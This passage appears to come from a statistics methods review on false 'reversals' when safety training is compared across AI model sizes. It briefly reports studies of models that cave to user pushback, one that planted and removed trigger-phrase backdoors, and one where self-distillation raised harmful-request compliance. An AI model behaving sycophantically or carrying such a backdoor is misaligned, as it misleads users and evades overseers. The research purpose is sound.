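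Canale trained small add-on adapters to correct several faults, including choosing false answers, stating risky dispositions such as a desire for power, and sycophancy. In a separate experiment on chat models from 0.5B to 14B parameters, Canale planted a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger phrase) and then tried to remove it. In each case, Canale fitted the compute needed to a power law, $N^\alpha$, where $N$ is model size.

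The verdict depends on how $\alpha$ compares with 1, the exponent at which the budget grows in proportion to model size. The verdict is "scaling helps" only if the whole confidence interval for $\alpha$ is below 0.9. The intervals reported here are wider than usual because they are adjusted for five analyses.

| Fault | Exponent, all sizes | Interval | Exponent from 7B up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
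| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.63 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.59 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 1.22 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | – | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Not estimable | – | – | Undetermined |

The two favourable verdicts apply to the whole range of model sizes taken together, not to its upper end alone. When Canale allowed the fit to bend, the local exponent at 72B was 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions. These exponents are close to 1, so the burden on the largest models may be growing about as fast as the models, though both intervals are wide (0.04 to 2.34 and 0.63 to 1.33). The evidence for a bend is good for dispositions (p = 0.003) and weaker for false answers (p = 0.02, which is not significant after correcting for five analyses).

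Part of the advantage for false answers comes from the models' different starting rates. The untrained 72B model already chose false answers 12% of the time, close to the 10% target, compared with 53% for the smallest model. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined.

Sycophancy shows why relying on one run at the largest size is risky. The planned 72B run needed so much more training than the 32B runs that the local exponent between the two sizes was 4.1. Canale then added two more seeds at 72B, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, about the same as the 14B and 32B models, so the jump had come from a single seed. With all three seeds, the overall exponent is 0.83, and the exponent from 7B up falls from 1.22 to 0.93.

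The backdoor results depend on whether the defender knows the trigger. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When it didn't, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, which left too few successful removals to fit an exponent.

Canale also proves a result that gives reason to expect exponents to rise with size. Suppose the burden is a sum of parts that follow different power laws, such as $10N^{0.2} + N^{1.2}$ with $N$ in billions. The slowly growing part dominates in small models and the fast-growing part in large ones. The burden is 11 at 1B and 32 at 10B, which gives an exponent of 0.46. Extrapolating from those two sizes predicts a burden of 91 at 100B, but the true value is 276. A power law fitted to small models always underestimates the burden in large ones if every part is positive and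 follows an exact power law. If some parts level off or disappear in large models, the fit can overestimate the burden instead.

The theorem does not cover the effect of safety training, because that effect can be negative, but a similar mixture could hide a coming reversal. Suppose training has a benefit of $10N^{0.1}$ points and a side effect that does $N^{0.6}$ points of harm, with $N$ in billions of parameters. The net effect, where negative values are benefits, is almost constant between 1B (−9.0) and 10B (−8.6), but it is zero at 100B and harmful above that. Someone who tested only up to 10B would need very precise measurements to notice the benefit shrinking, and a straight line through the 1B and 10B values against $\log N$ would still predict a benefit of about 8 points at 100B.

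### Partial pooling

A team that has tested a 70B model and got a noisy estimate of +3 could use that estimate alone, or it could assume that the effect is the same at every size and use the overall average of −2.7. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) describes these as the extremes of no shrinkage and full shrinkage. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each estimate toward a common value, by an amount depending on how noisy that estimate is.

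The usual version is the normal hierarchical model. It has two levels:

$$d_i \sim \text{Normal}(\Delta_i, \text{SE}_i^2), \qquad \Delta_i \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2).$$

The estimate $d_i$ varies around the true effect $\Delta_i$ because of sampling noise, and the true effects vary around an overall average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If $\mu$ and $\tau$ are known, the best estimate of the effect at size $i$ is

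$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \lambda_i d_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\mu, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_i^2}.$$

A precise estimate has $\lambda$ close to 1 and hardly moves. A noisy one moves most of the way to the average.

A standard formula estimates $\tau^2$ from the heterogeneity statistic, 6.45 for the invented data, by subtracting the value expected from noise alone:

$$\tau^2 = \frac{6.45 - 2}{W - \sum w^2/W} = \frac{4.45}{0.386} = 11.5.$$

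So $\tau$ is 3.4 points. Averaging the three effects with weights of $1/(\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2)$ gives $\mu = -2.1$. At 70B, $\lambda = 11.5/(11.5 + 9) = 0.56$, so the pooled estimate is $0.56 \times 3 + 0.44 \times (-2.1) \approx +0.8$. The pooled estimates at 1B and 7B are −5.0 and −2.0.

Partial pooling also lowers the probability of harm at 70B. Without pooling, the estimate is one standard error above zero, so the probability is 84% if all possible effects are treated as equally plausible beforehand. The pooled estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.56 \times 9} \approx 2.2$, so it is 0.34 standard deviations above zero and the probability is 63%.

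These results depend heavily on $\tau$, which can barely be estimated from three model sizes. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 28 points. The probability of harm would be about 10% if $\tau$ were 1 point and about 81% if it were 10. Both figures allow for uncertainty in $\mu$. A team should therefore report the probability for several values of $\tau$, or use a prior for $\tau$ based on how much the effects of similar interventions have varied with model size.

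The model also assumes that the sizes are exchangeable. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) explains this to mean that the effects are similar in distribution and interchangeable before anyone sees the data. That is reasonable for hospitals, but less so for model sizes. Someone who expects the effect to change steadily with size does not regard 1B, 7B and 70B as interchangeable, and should pull the estimates toward a trend line instead of a common average. The invented data lie so close to a line that the estimated variation around it is zero. The estimate at 70B is then the line's value of +2.9, with a standard error of 2.6, and the probability of harm is 87%. The same data therefore give a probability of harm of 63% or 87%, depending on whether the analyst expected a trend before seeing them.

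Partial pooling has a good record where exchangeability is plausible. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), one of several recent attempts to make it routine in trials, notes that evidence from identical late-stage trials suggests shrunken subgroup estimates can predict results better than standard ones. Healthcare Economist (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes using partial pooling to stabilise estimates for subgroups such as regions. The method is a useful check on a surprising result in one large model, because the estimate for the model with the fewest runs moves furthest toward the rest.

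### The probability of a reversal

Bayesian subset analysis extends this approach to judging how likely a reversal is. Bayman and colleagues trace it to a 1991 method by Dixon and Simon, who put almost no prior restriction on a treatment's overall effect but assumed that its interactions with patient characteristics were exchangeable and centred on zero. This makes reversals unlikely under the prior. Dixon and Simon would not shrink a subgroup with the others if it was of special interest beforehand. A team with a specific reason to expect harm at 70B could likewise exempt that model size from the shrinkage.

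In the version by Bayman and colleagues, the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The probability that $K$ effects drawn from it do not all have the same sign is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = 1 - \Phi(\mu/\tau)^K - \left[1 - \Phi(\mu/\tau)\right]^K.$$

Averaging this over the prior for $\mu$ and $\tau$ gives the probability of a reversal before seeing any data. In their examples it was 16% for two groups, 24% for three and 37% for seven. Under this model, the prior probability of a reversal rises with the number of sizes tested, so the posterior probability means little unless it is compared with the prior.

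The Bayes factor measures how much the data change the odds. When Bayman and colleagues compared men and women in the aneurysm trial, the probability of a reversal rose from 16% to 64%. The odds went from 0.19 to 1.75, so the Bayes factor is about 9 in favour of a reversal. On the two scales they cite, this counts as "substantial" or "positive" evidence, well short of the strongest category on each.

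To repeat the calculation for the invented data, suppose as a prior that $\tau$ is 3.4 and $\mu$ is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The prior probability of a reversal among three sizes is then 22%, the posterior probability is about 67%, and the Bayes factor is about 7. This result appears to favor a reversal more than the Gail–Simon p-value of 0.31 does because the Gail–Simon test counts a benefit that shrinks to zero as no reversal, whereas the Bayesian model puts about half of the probability on the harmful side when the estimated effect is close to zero.

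In another comparison from the aneurysm trial, the success rate was 64% with cooling and 63% without it among patients who had surgery within a week, and 83% with cooling and 61% without it among those who had surgery later. Both estimates favour cooling, yet the probability of a reversal doubled from 16% before the data to 32% after. Bayman and colleagues rated the resulting Bayes factor of 2.5 as not worth more than a bare mention.

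For a developer, the probability that the training does enough harm to matter is more useful than the probability that it does any harm. In the partially pooled analysis, the training has a 63% probability of doing some harm at 70B, but only a 29% probability of doing more than 2 points of harm. These results may still justify more runs before training a large model, but they are not evidence that the method backfires.

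### Variation across prompts

Machine learning offers more flexible ways to find where an effect changes sign. A causal forest, for example, grows thousands of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data in two, using the characteristic and cut-off that make the estimated effects on the two sides differ most. Each tree uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so a chance pattern that creates a split cannot also exaggerate the difference across it. To estimate the effect for a new case, the forest compares treated and untreated cases that often fall into the same final groups as the new case. Related methods train one model to predict outcomes with the treatment and another to predict them without it, then subtract the second prediction from the first.

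All these methods need many independent cases, both treated and untreated, for every combination of characteristics for which they estimate an effect. Studies of model size rarely have them. Three sizes can be split in only two places, and splitting at both gives back the original three estimates. Five trained and five control runs at each size would be expensive but would give a forest only 30 cases. Adding other characteristics, such as the developer or the amount of pretraining data, makes estimation harder because they often change along with size. Entering each run's answers as separate cases would not help, because answers from the same run are not independent and there would still be only 30 runs.

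These methods are much better suited to prompts, because a safety test can include thousands of them, varying in topic, length, language, and how openly they ask for something harmful. The trained and control models can also answer the same prompt, whereas a patient can't both receive a treatment and go without it. Researchers can therefore calculate a noisy difference for each prompt and use an ordinary random forest to predict it from the prompt's characteristics.

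The number of prompts can overstate how much independent data a test set contains. The 2,000 sycophancy items in Canale's test set came from only 55 questions, each asked by many fictional users. Researchers should therefore keep related prompts together when they split the data for fitting and checking. They should also check that the pattern holds in training runs they did not use to fit the forest, because it may otherwise apply to only one pair of models.

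Knowing which prompts a method helps with can explain an apparent reversal between model sizes. Suppose safety training reduces bad answers to direct requests by 10 points but increases them by 5 points when the request is part of a story. If these effects are the same at 7B and 70B but the mix of test prompts differs, the average effect can still have opposite signs at the two sizes.

| Prompt type | Effect at both sizes | Share of 7B test | Share of 70B test |
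|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | −10 | 80% | 20% |
| Request within a story | +5 | 20% | 80% |
| **Average effect** | | **−7** | **+2** |

The average at 7B is $0.8 \times (-10) + 0.2 \times 5 = -7$, and at 70B it is $0.2 \times (-10) + 0.8 \times 5 = +2$. With enough runs and prompts, every test of a reversal would be significant, even though model size does not influence the effect. The mix of prompts could differ in this way if a team kept only the prompts that each untrained model failed. A larger model might already refuse most direct requests, leaving mainly stories in its test.

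The mix of questions can also affect size trends. Canale found that untrained models agreed with a user's stated view 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest, but the increase came mostly from political questions. A test with fewer political questions would have shown a flatter trend.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the effect for each type of prompt and averaging with the same weights at every model size. In the example, weighting the types equally gives an average of −2.5 at both 7B and 70B. If the effects for each type differ between sizes, the choice of weights can still determine the sign of the average, so researchers should choose the weights in advance to match the mix of requests they expect the deployed model to receive.

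## Measurement and training choices that can create a reversal

A reversal can be statistically significant and still come from the measurement or the training settings rather than from safety training as such. The measurement may work differently on small and large models, or the training settings may suit only one size. Standard errors account only for chance, so they don't reflect these problems, and repeating the experiment with the same setup reproduces them. The uneven mix of prompts in the last example was a problem of this kind.

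### The wording of the test

Researchers often test sycophancy by asking a model a factual question, objecting to its correct answer and checking whether it gives in. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, compared several kinds of objection, including a simple one ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") and an emotional one that began "That answer really upsets me". They counted the questions on which one of these two objections made the model switch to a wrong answer and the other didn't. Llama-3.2-1B switched only after the emotional objection on 32 questions and only after the simple one on 8, an odds ratio of 32/8 = 4.0. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the counts were 13 and 32, a ratio of 0.41. Both results were significant after correcting for six comparisons, so Llama seemed more susceptible to the emotional objection and Qwen to the simple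 one.

But the original study used a single sentence for each kind of objection. In a preregistered follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the same researchers wrote five paraphrases of each and tested eight chat models on a larger set of questions.

| Model | Only emotional worked | Only simple worked | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11 | 11 | 1.00 |
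| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15 | 37 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28 | 35 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 49 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 33 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 30 | 35 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 51 | 29 | 1.76 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 45 | 19 | 2.37 |

After paraphrasing, the ratio in Llama-1B fell from 4.0 to 0.86, which is indistinguishable from 1. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that their earlier result was specific to particular sentences. The questions also changed, so the wording may not explain all of the drop, but the drop is roughly three standard errors on the log scale, which is too large to attribute to chance. The effects in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B kept their opposite signs after the paraphrasing, and both are significant.

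This crossover is between model families and kinds of pressure, not between sizes. No Qwen ratio is above 1. The Llama ratios go from below 1 at 1B to above 1 at 3B and 8B, but a split of 30 to 35 is only 0.6 standard errors from even, and the two-size test requires 1.64. Meta also made the two smaller Llamas by cutting down the 8B model and training the result on outputs from larger models, so the three are not independent. The experiment included no models without safety training, so it could not have measured the effect of that training at any size.

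Still, a single sentence could create a false reversal between sizes in the same way. Suppose emotional and simple objections are equally effective on average, but individual sentences vary in effectiveness with a standard deviation of 8 points. A comparison of one sentence of each kind then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 8 = 11.3$ points, no matter how many questions the researchers ask. Five sentences of each kind would reduce it to 5.1. Researchers can check for this problem by using several paraphrases and seeing whether the sign holds across them.

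Paraphrases do not help if the test covers only one kind of pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven frontier models two kinds of pushback on moral questions: the user either asserted the opposite verdict or disputed the answer without offering one. A fairly confident opposing opinion changed gpt-5-mini's verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than no pushback did, compared with 13.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For a hedged dispute, the increases were 4.7 points for gpt-5-mini and 21.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. So gpt-5-mini is 25 points more sycophantic than Claude Haiku 4.5 when tested with the opinion, but 17 points less when tested with the dispute. Across ten of the models, rankings based on opinions and rankings based on disputes had an average correlation of about zero (−0.01), although rankings within each kind of pushback agreed well.

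### Which answers count as failures

A model that stops defending a correct answer may switch to a wrong one or withdraw its answer without giving another. From the same Qwen-1.5B replies, Aamir and Bin Adil got an odds ratio of 0.41 when they counted only wrong answers as failures, but 1.47 when they also counted withdrawn answers. The second ratio is not significant on its own (p = 0.079), so it does not establish that emotional pressure is the more effective kind.

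Much of the change probably comes from the paraphrases. Some of the new sentences left out the request to reconsider, and models responded to the remark instead of the question. For example, models told that their friends disagreed explained that they had no friends. The judge (a second language model that graded the replies) recorded these as withdrawn answers. The original sentences produced withdrawals 0.9% of the time, while three of the new paraphrases produced them 25% to 30% of the time, mostly for emotional and social pressure. When the researchers had the withdrawals regraded, between half and 99% of them, depending on the model, were deflections of this kind.

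Safety training could easily produce the same confusion, because it often makes models more hesitant. Suppose training reduces wrong answers by 6 points at both 1B and 70B, but increases withdrawn answers by 10 points at 1B and 2 points at 70B. If only wrong answers count, the effect is −6 points at both sizes. If withdrawals also count, it is +4 at 1B and −4 at 70B. Reporting the two outcomes separately exposes the problem, as does reading a sample of the withdrawals.

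Neither way of counting is always right. When someone needs an answer, a model that withdraws a correct one may serve them badly, but less badly than a model that insists on a wrong one.

### Judges, answer formats and numerical precision

An automated judge makes mistakes, but not every kind of mistake can change the sign of an effect. If the true rate of bad answers is $p$, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the bad answers and a share $f$ of the good ones, the measured rate is

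$$m = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)p.$$

When $s$ and $f$ are the same for trained and untrained models, the measured effect is $(s-f)$ times the true one. The judge then makes the effect look smaller but cannot reverse it, provided it flags bad answers more often than good ones.

The measured effect can change sign if training alters the judge's error rates. Suppose training cuts the true rate of bad answers from 20% to 14%, and the judge catches 90% of bad answers from both the untrained and trained models. It also wrongly flags 5% of good answers from the untrained models and 15% from the trained models, perhaps because the trained models' answers are full of warnings. The measured rate then rises from 22% to 25.5%, so a real benefit looks like a harm. If this happens at only one model size, it creates a false reversal between sizes.

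To rule out a reversal caused by scoring errors, researchers need human labels for both trained and untrained models at each size. Aamir and Bin Adil found that their judge agreed with one of them on 81% of 200 replies, but all the replies came from a 1B and a 1.5B model, so the judge's accuracy on larger models is unknown. Cruder scoring can be much less accurate. In their earlier experiment, a program that searched replies for the correct answer missed many cases of giving in, because a reply like "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct answer, "Mars". This lowered the measured rate of giving in by about 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama.

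*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that scoring refusals by keyword instead of with a judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The answer format also affected scores. Models scored 19.6 points better on a sycophancy test when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list, but only 4.8 points better on a bias test.

Using the same format for trained and untrained models at every size will often cancel out the format's effect on the comparison, but models can react to a change of format in opposite directions. In the main experiment, Gringras ran models inside a program that split each question into parts, sent them to the model in separate calls, and usually dropped the answer options. On the same sycophancy questions, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A team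 that reports a reversal should therefore check that it also appears with a second answer format.

Numerical precision can also affect the result. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, about one label in ten changed. Precision could be confounded with size, because large models often have to run at lower precision to fit in memory. Changes that go equally in both directions would leave the rate of bad answers about the same, but if 7% of labels went from good to bad and 3% from bad to good, the rate would rise by 4 points. Using the same precision for trained and untrained models removes most of the risk. Rerunning the small models at the large models' precision takes little compute and tests for the rest.

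### Models with little room to move

Training can hardly improve a model that almost never misbehaves or worsen one that nearly always does. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) illustrates this with a health score capped at 100. An underlying improvement of 15 points appears as 15 for patients who start at 40 or 80, but as 5 for those who start at 95.

Something similar happened when Huang and Zhang tested whether a model resists pushback better if its first answer includes its reasoning. Including the reasoning reduced the effect of pushback by an average of 3.1 points across nine models. But pushback had moved four of those models by 5 points or less, which left little effect to reduce. Among the other five, the average reduction was 6.3 points.

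A floor can hide a benefit, but it can't turn one into a harm unless training also has a harmful side effect. Suppose that at every size, training prevents 40% of the bad answers a model would have given and introduces new ones on 2% of prompts. A small model that starts at 30% bad answers falls to $0.6 \times 30 + 2 = 20\%$, while a large model that starts at 3% rises to 3.8%. Training is harmful whenever the starting rate is below 5%. In this example $\Delta(s)$ really does change sign with size, even though training does the same thing to both models. On harder prompts that raised the large model's starting rate to 30%, training would help it as much as it helps the small one.

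Researchers should therefore publish the untrained rate at each size and, if they can, compare sizes on prompts where the starting rates are similar. The same question applies to the published reversal in consistency training.

Starting rates also complicate a result in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). In self-distillation, a model learns to answer as it would if its prompt contained some extra text. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the single word "Excellent" as the extra text, trained on 20 harmful requests that the models initially handled safely, and used each updated model as the teacher for the next step. Qwen3 14B's rate of compliance with harmful requests in a separate benchmark rose from 31% to 97%.

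They then repeated the procedure on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. Compliance with harmful requests fell slightly in the 0.6B model, but the change in compliance rose steadily with model size, reaching about +64 points at 32B. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the procedure makes the smallest model safer and the largest much more dangerous.

The smaller models were more compliant to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. A model whose compliance rises 64 points cannot have started above 36%. Dividing each increase by the room available would allow a fairer comparison. By that measure, the 14B model's compliance rose 66 of a possible 69 points, or 96%.

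A ceiling cannot cause a decrease, so limited room for an increase is probably not the whole explanation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to the extra text, which gives self-distillation more to amplify. The decrease at 0.6B might be real or noise. Either way, self-distillation is the source of the harm in this experiment, not a safety measure, so the result is evidence about how a risk grows with model size rather than whether safety training backfires.

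Choosing prompts by how the untrained model answered them causes a related problem. Huang and Zhang sometimes started a conversation from a verdict the model gave in only a minority of its attempts. When a user then objected, nine of ten models moved back toward their usual verdict by 32.5 to 76.8 points, almost regardless of what the user said. Most of this shift was a return to normal rather than sycophancy. Similarly, a team that tests each model only on prompts its untrained version failed will see an improvement even if the training is useless, and the improvement will be largest at whichever size gives the most erratic answers. Running the untrained model on the same prompts a second time shows how much of the improvement comes from training.

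### Small models that cannot do what they are asked

A model may give no harmful help simply because it cannot follow the request. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) evaluated 26 models with 124M to 4B parameters on five standard tests. Harmful replies scored 0, safe ones 1, and ambiguous or irrelevant ones 0.5, so a model that produced only gibberish would score 0.5. Ambiguous replies were common, especially for complicated prompts, and the ranking of the models changed considerably depending on how Shaik and colleagues treated those replies.

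Training that makes a small model more coherent can then appear to make it more dangerous. Here is an invented example for a 1B model:

| Outcome | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 30% | 35% |
| Gibberish | 60% | 5% |
| Refusal | 10% | 60% |
| Average score (higher is safer) | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Harmful share of coherent replies | 75% | 37% |

Training raises the small model's rate of harmful replies by 5 points, but its average score improves, and so does its behaviour when it replies coherently. If a 70B model is coherent both before and after training, its rate of harmful replies will fall, and the effect will seem to reverse between the two sizes.

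The rise in harmful replies is real and matters to anyone about to release that 1B model. But it comes from a gain in ability, so it isn't evidence for someone planning to train a 70B model that the method weakens refusals. Reporting gibberish as its own category lets readers distinguish a gain in ability from weaker refusals.

Researchers can also measure ability and willingness separately. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures a model's ability with harmless questions on related knowledge, then multiplies it by the model's willingness to answer dangerous questions to estimate how dangerous the model is. Suppose training lowers willingness from 80% to 60% at both sizes, but also raises the small model's ability from 10% to 20% while leaving the large model's at 80%. The product rises from 8% to 12% in the small model and falls from 64% to 48% in the large one, even though willingness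 fell equally in both.

Measuring a model's ability cannot replace measuring its willingness. In simulated crimes, *VirtualCrime* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally competent, acting without failure on 85.2% and 84.2% of turns, but their "over-harm" rates were 18.3% and 5.0%.

### Averages with opposite signs

Researchers who agree on every individual result can still disagree about the sign of the average. Some average changes in percentage points, and others average changes in log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of two kinds of prompt:

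| Prompts | Untrained | Trained | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures common | 50% | 40% | −10 | −0.41 |
| Failures rare | 1% | 4% | +3 | +1.42 |
| **Average change** | | | **−3.5** | **+0.51** |

Averaged over the two kinds of failure, training is beneficial in percentage points but harmful in log-odds, because log-odds give more weight to the rare failure's fourfold rise from 1% to 4%. If the same training reduced both kinds of failure in a smaller model, an analyst using log-odds would report a reversal between the models, while an analyst using percentage points would report a benefit in both.

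White and Elbourne point out that changing the measure cannot remove a qualitative interaction. This holds for any single pair of rates, because the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio all agree about which rate is higher. Averages of these measures can disagree about the direction of the change only when the effects differ in sign across prompts. Researchers can detect this by showing the change for each kind of prompt. If the test resembles real use, percentage points are usually the best choice for the average, since they correspond to the number of bad answers users will get. But if the rare failures are the catastrophic ones, none of these averages is a good summary.

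The choice of measure can change which group seems to have the larger effect. *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2025) gives an example in which a treatment raises a rate from 10% to 48% in one group and from 42% to 84% in another. The second group has the larger difference but the smaller ratio and odds ratio.

Odds ratios can also vary between groups just because the mix of cases varies, as *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) warns. Pooling easy and hard prompts pulls an odds ratio toward 1 even if the ratio is the same for every prompt. If trained and untrained models answer the same prompts, this can make a benefit appear to fade but not to reverse.

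### Settings tuned at one size

The invented-word method of O'Brien and colleagues worked better at 120B than at 30B or 550B, possibly because they tuned its training settings only at 120B. They concluded that settings optimised for one size may not carry over to others, and that size itself is probably not the main reason for the difference.

Their experiments show that the method is sensitive to the amount of training data. With the 120B model, they tried nine amounts from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and left the other settings unchanged. The smallest amount had little effect. The best result came from 300 million tokens, after which the model gave risky advice 26% of the time, compared with 38% after 1.8 billion. Some of that gap may be noise, since the main 300-million-token model, trained on a different sample of documents, gave risky advice 21% of the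 time. But if the best amount also depends on model size, 300 million tokens could be too few for one model and too many for another.

A poor choice of settings can turn a benefit into a harm. Suppose that the effect of some method is

$$\Delta = -10 + 15\left(\log_{10}\frac{r}{r^*}\right)^2,$$

where $r$ is the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and $r^*$ is the best learning rate for that size. If the best rate is ten times lower at 70B than at 7B, a team that tunes at 7B and copies the setting will get −10 at 7B and +5 at 70B. Enough runs would make this reversal as significant as anyone could want. Retuning at 70B would give −10 at both sizes.

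Experiments with a fixed recipe therefore test something different from experiments with a retuned one. Keeping the recipe fixed shows what happens when a developer copies settings from a small model to a large one. This is often the case that matters in practice, because tuning at full size takes a lot of compute; a single 120B run took O'Brien and colleagues about 690 processor-hours. A fixed recipe also gives researchers fewer chances to search for the result they want. However, "the same recipe" is ambiguous across sizes. If the number of training tokens stays the same, a larger model gets far fewer tokens per parameter, and there is no neutral rule for choosing which of the two to hold constant.

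Retuning at each size shows whether the method can help at that size at all, which is what people usually mean when they say a method "backfires at scale". The comparison is fair only if every size gets the same tuning effort. Suppose a method has no effect, and a team tries nine settings on a small model but only one on a large model, with a standard error of 3 points for each estimate. The best of the nine will show a benefit of about 4.5 points on average by chance, while the large model's estimate is as likely to show harm as benefit. The team can avoid this bias by retraining with the chosen settings and using only the new runs to estimate the effect.

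Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported each model at the stage of training with the highest harmful compliance on a separate set of questions, after excluding stages at which more than 5% of replies were gibberish. This suits their aim of showing how bad self-distillation can get, but it means their trend with size describes the worst case found at each size rather than the effect of a fixed amount of training.

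The retuned comparison matters more for a claim that safety training itself changes sign. A full search at the largest size may take too much compute, but trying a few learning rates and amounts of data there takes much less. If one of these settings produces a benefit that holds up in new runs, the original reversal is a good reason not to copy the small model's settings, but no reason to abandon the method.

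## Many comparisons and undeclared analysis choices

False reversals become more common as a study includes more interventions, behaviours and model sizes. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity. It can also affect a study that reports a single test if the researchers chose that test after seeing the data.

### Counting the possible reversals

A study of $m$ interventions, $b$ behaviours and $K$ model sizes can look for a reversal between every pair of sizes, which gives

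$$m \times b \times \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

possible reversals. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested seven methods of training a model to agree with itself, on four faults and seven models. A study that ran every method on every model would have $7 \times 4 \times 21 = 588$ pairs to compare. With only three sizes there would still be 84.

The table gives the expected number of false reversals in the 84-pair study if all the estimates are independent. In the first row, no method has any effect. In the second, half of the 28 combinations of method and fault have a real benefit of three standard errors at one model size and no effect at the other two. Neither row contains a true reversal.

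| True effects | Opposite signs | Two-size test on every pair | Gail–Simon test, once per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Half the combinations help at one size only | 42 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Comparing raw signs gives 42 false reversals on average in both rows, because every pair includes at least one size with no effect, where the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative. The two-size test has a false-positive rate of 0.5% when neither size has an effect, so the first row averages $84 \times 0.005 = 0.42$ false reversals. In the second row, 28 pairs combine a size that has a real benefit with one that has no effect. The false-positive rate for these pairs is 4.6%, so they contribute 1.3 false reversals on average, and the other 56 pairs contribute 0.3. The chance of at least one false reversal is 33% in the first row and 78% in the second. Testing all three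 sizes together produces fewer false reversals, partly because it needs only 28 tests.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose a team tests eight combinations of method and fault for a reversal between 7B and 70B, and gets the (invented) p-values below. Each p-value is small only if there is evidence of both benefit and harm, so the team needs to correct only for testing eight combinations. The last three columns show the thresholds for three common corrections at the 5% level.

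| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

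Without a correction, the team would report five reversals. Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with 0.05/8 and leaves one reversal. Holm's method takes the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests that remain, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold, which leaves two reversals. Both methods keep the chance of any false reversal to at most 5%, and Holm's never finds fewer reversals than Bonferroni's.

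The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, then accepts that one and everything above it. Here it accepts four. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported reversals that are false. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team choosing which training methods to rerun at 70B, since one wasted rerun in twenty is tolerable. Holm's method is better for a headline claim that a particular training method backfires. Holm's method also works however the tests are correlated, while Benjamini–Hochberg needs independence or certain kinds of positive correlation.

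The choice of correction can matter a lot in real data. *Consistency Training* lists 28 p-values, one for each combination of method and fault, for whether the method changed the fault in a consistent direction across training runs. Thirteen are below 0.05. Six remain significant after the Bonferroni correction that the study used, and the same six would remain significant with Holm's method, but twelve would with Benjamini–Hochberg.

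These corrections are often stricter than necessary for reversals. If none of 28 combinations had an effect at either size, two-size tests with a Bonferroni correction would produce a false reversal about 0.02% of the time, not 5%. When the tests are independent, the conditional method from Zhao and colleagues recovers some of the lost power by dropping combinations with large p-values. A two-size p-value is above 0.5 whenever both estimates have the same sign, so if only four of the 28 combinations show opposite signs, the team can drop the other 24 and multiply its smallest p-value by $2 \times 4 = 8$ instead of 28.

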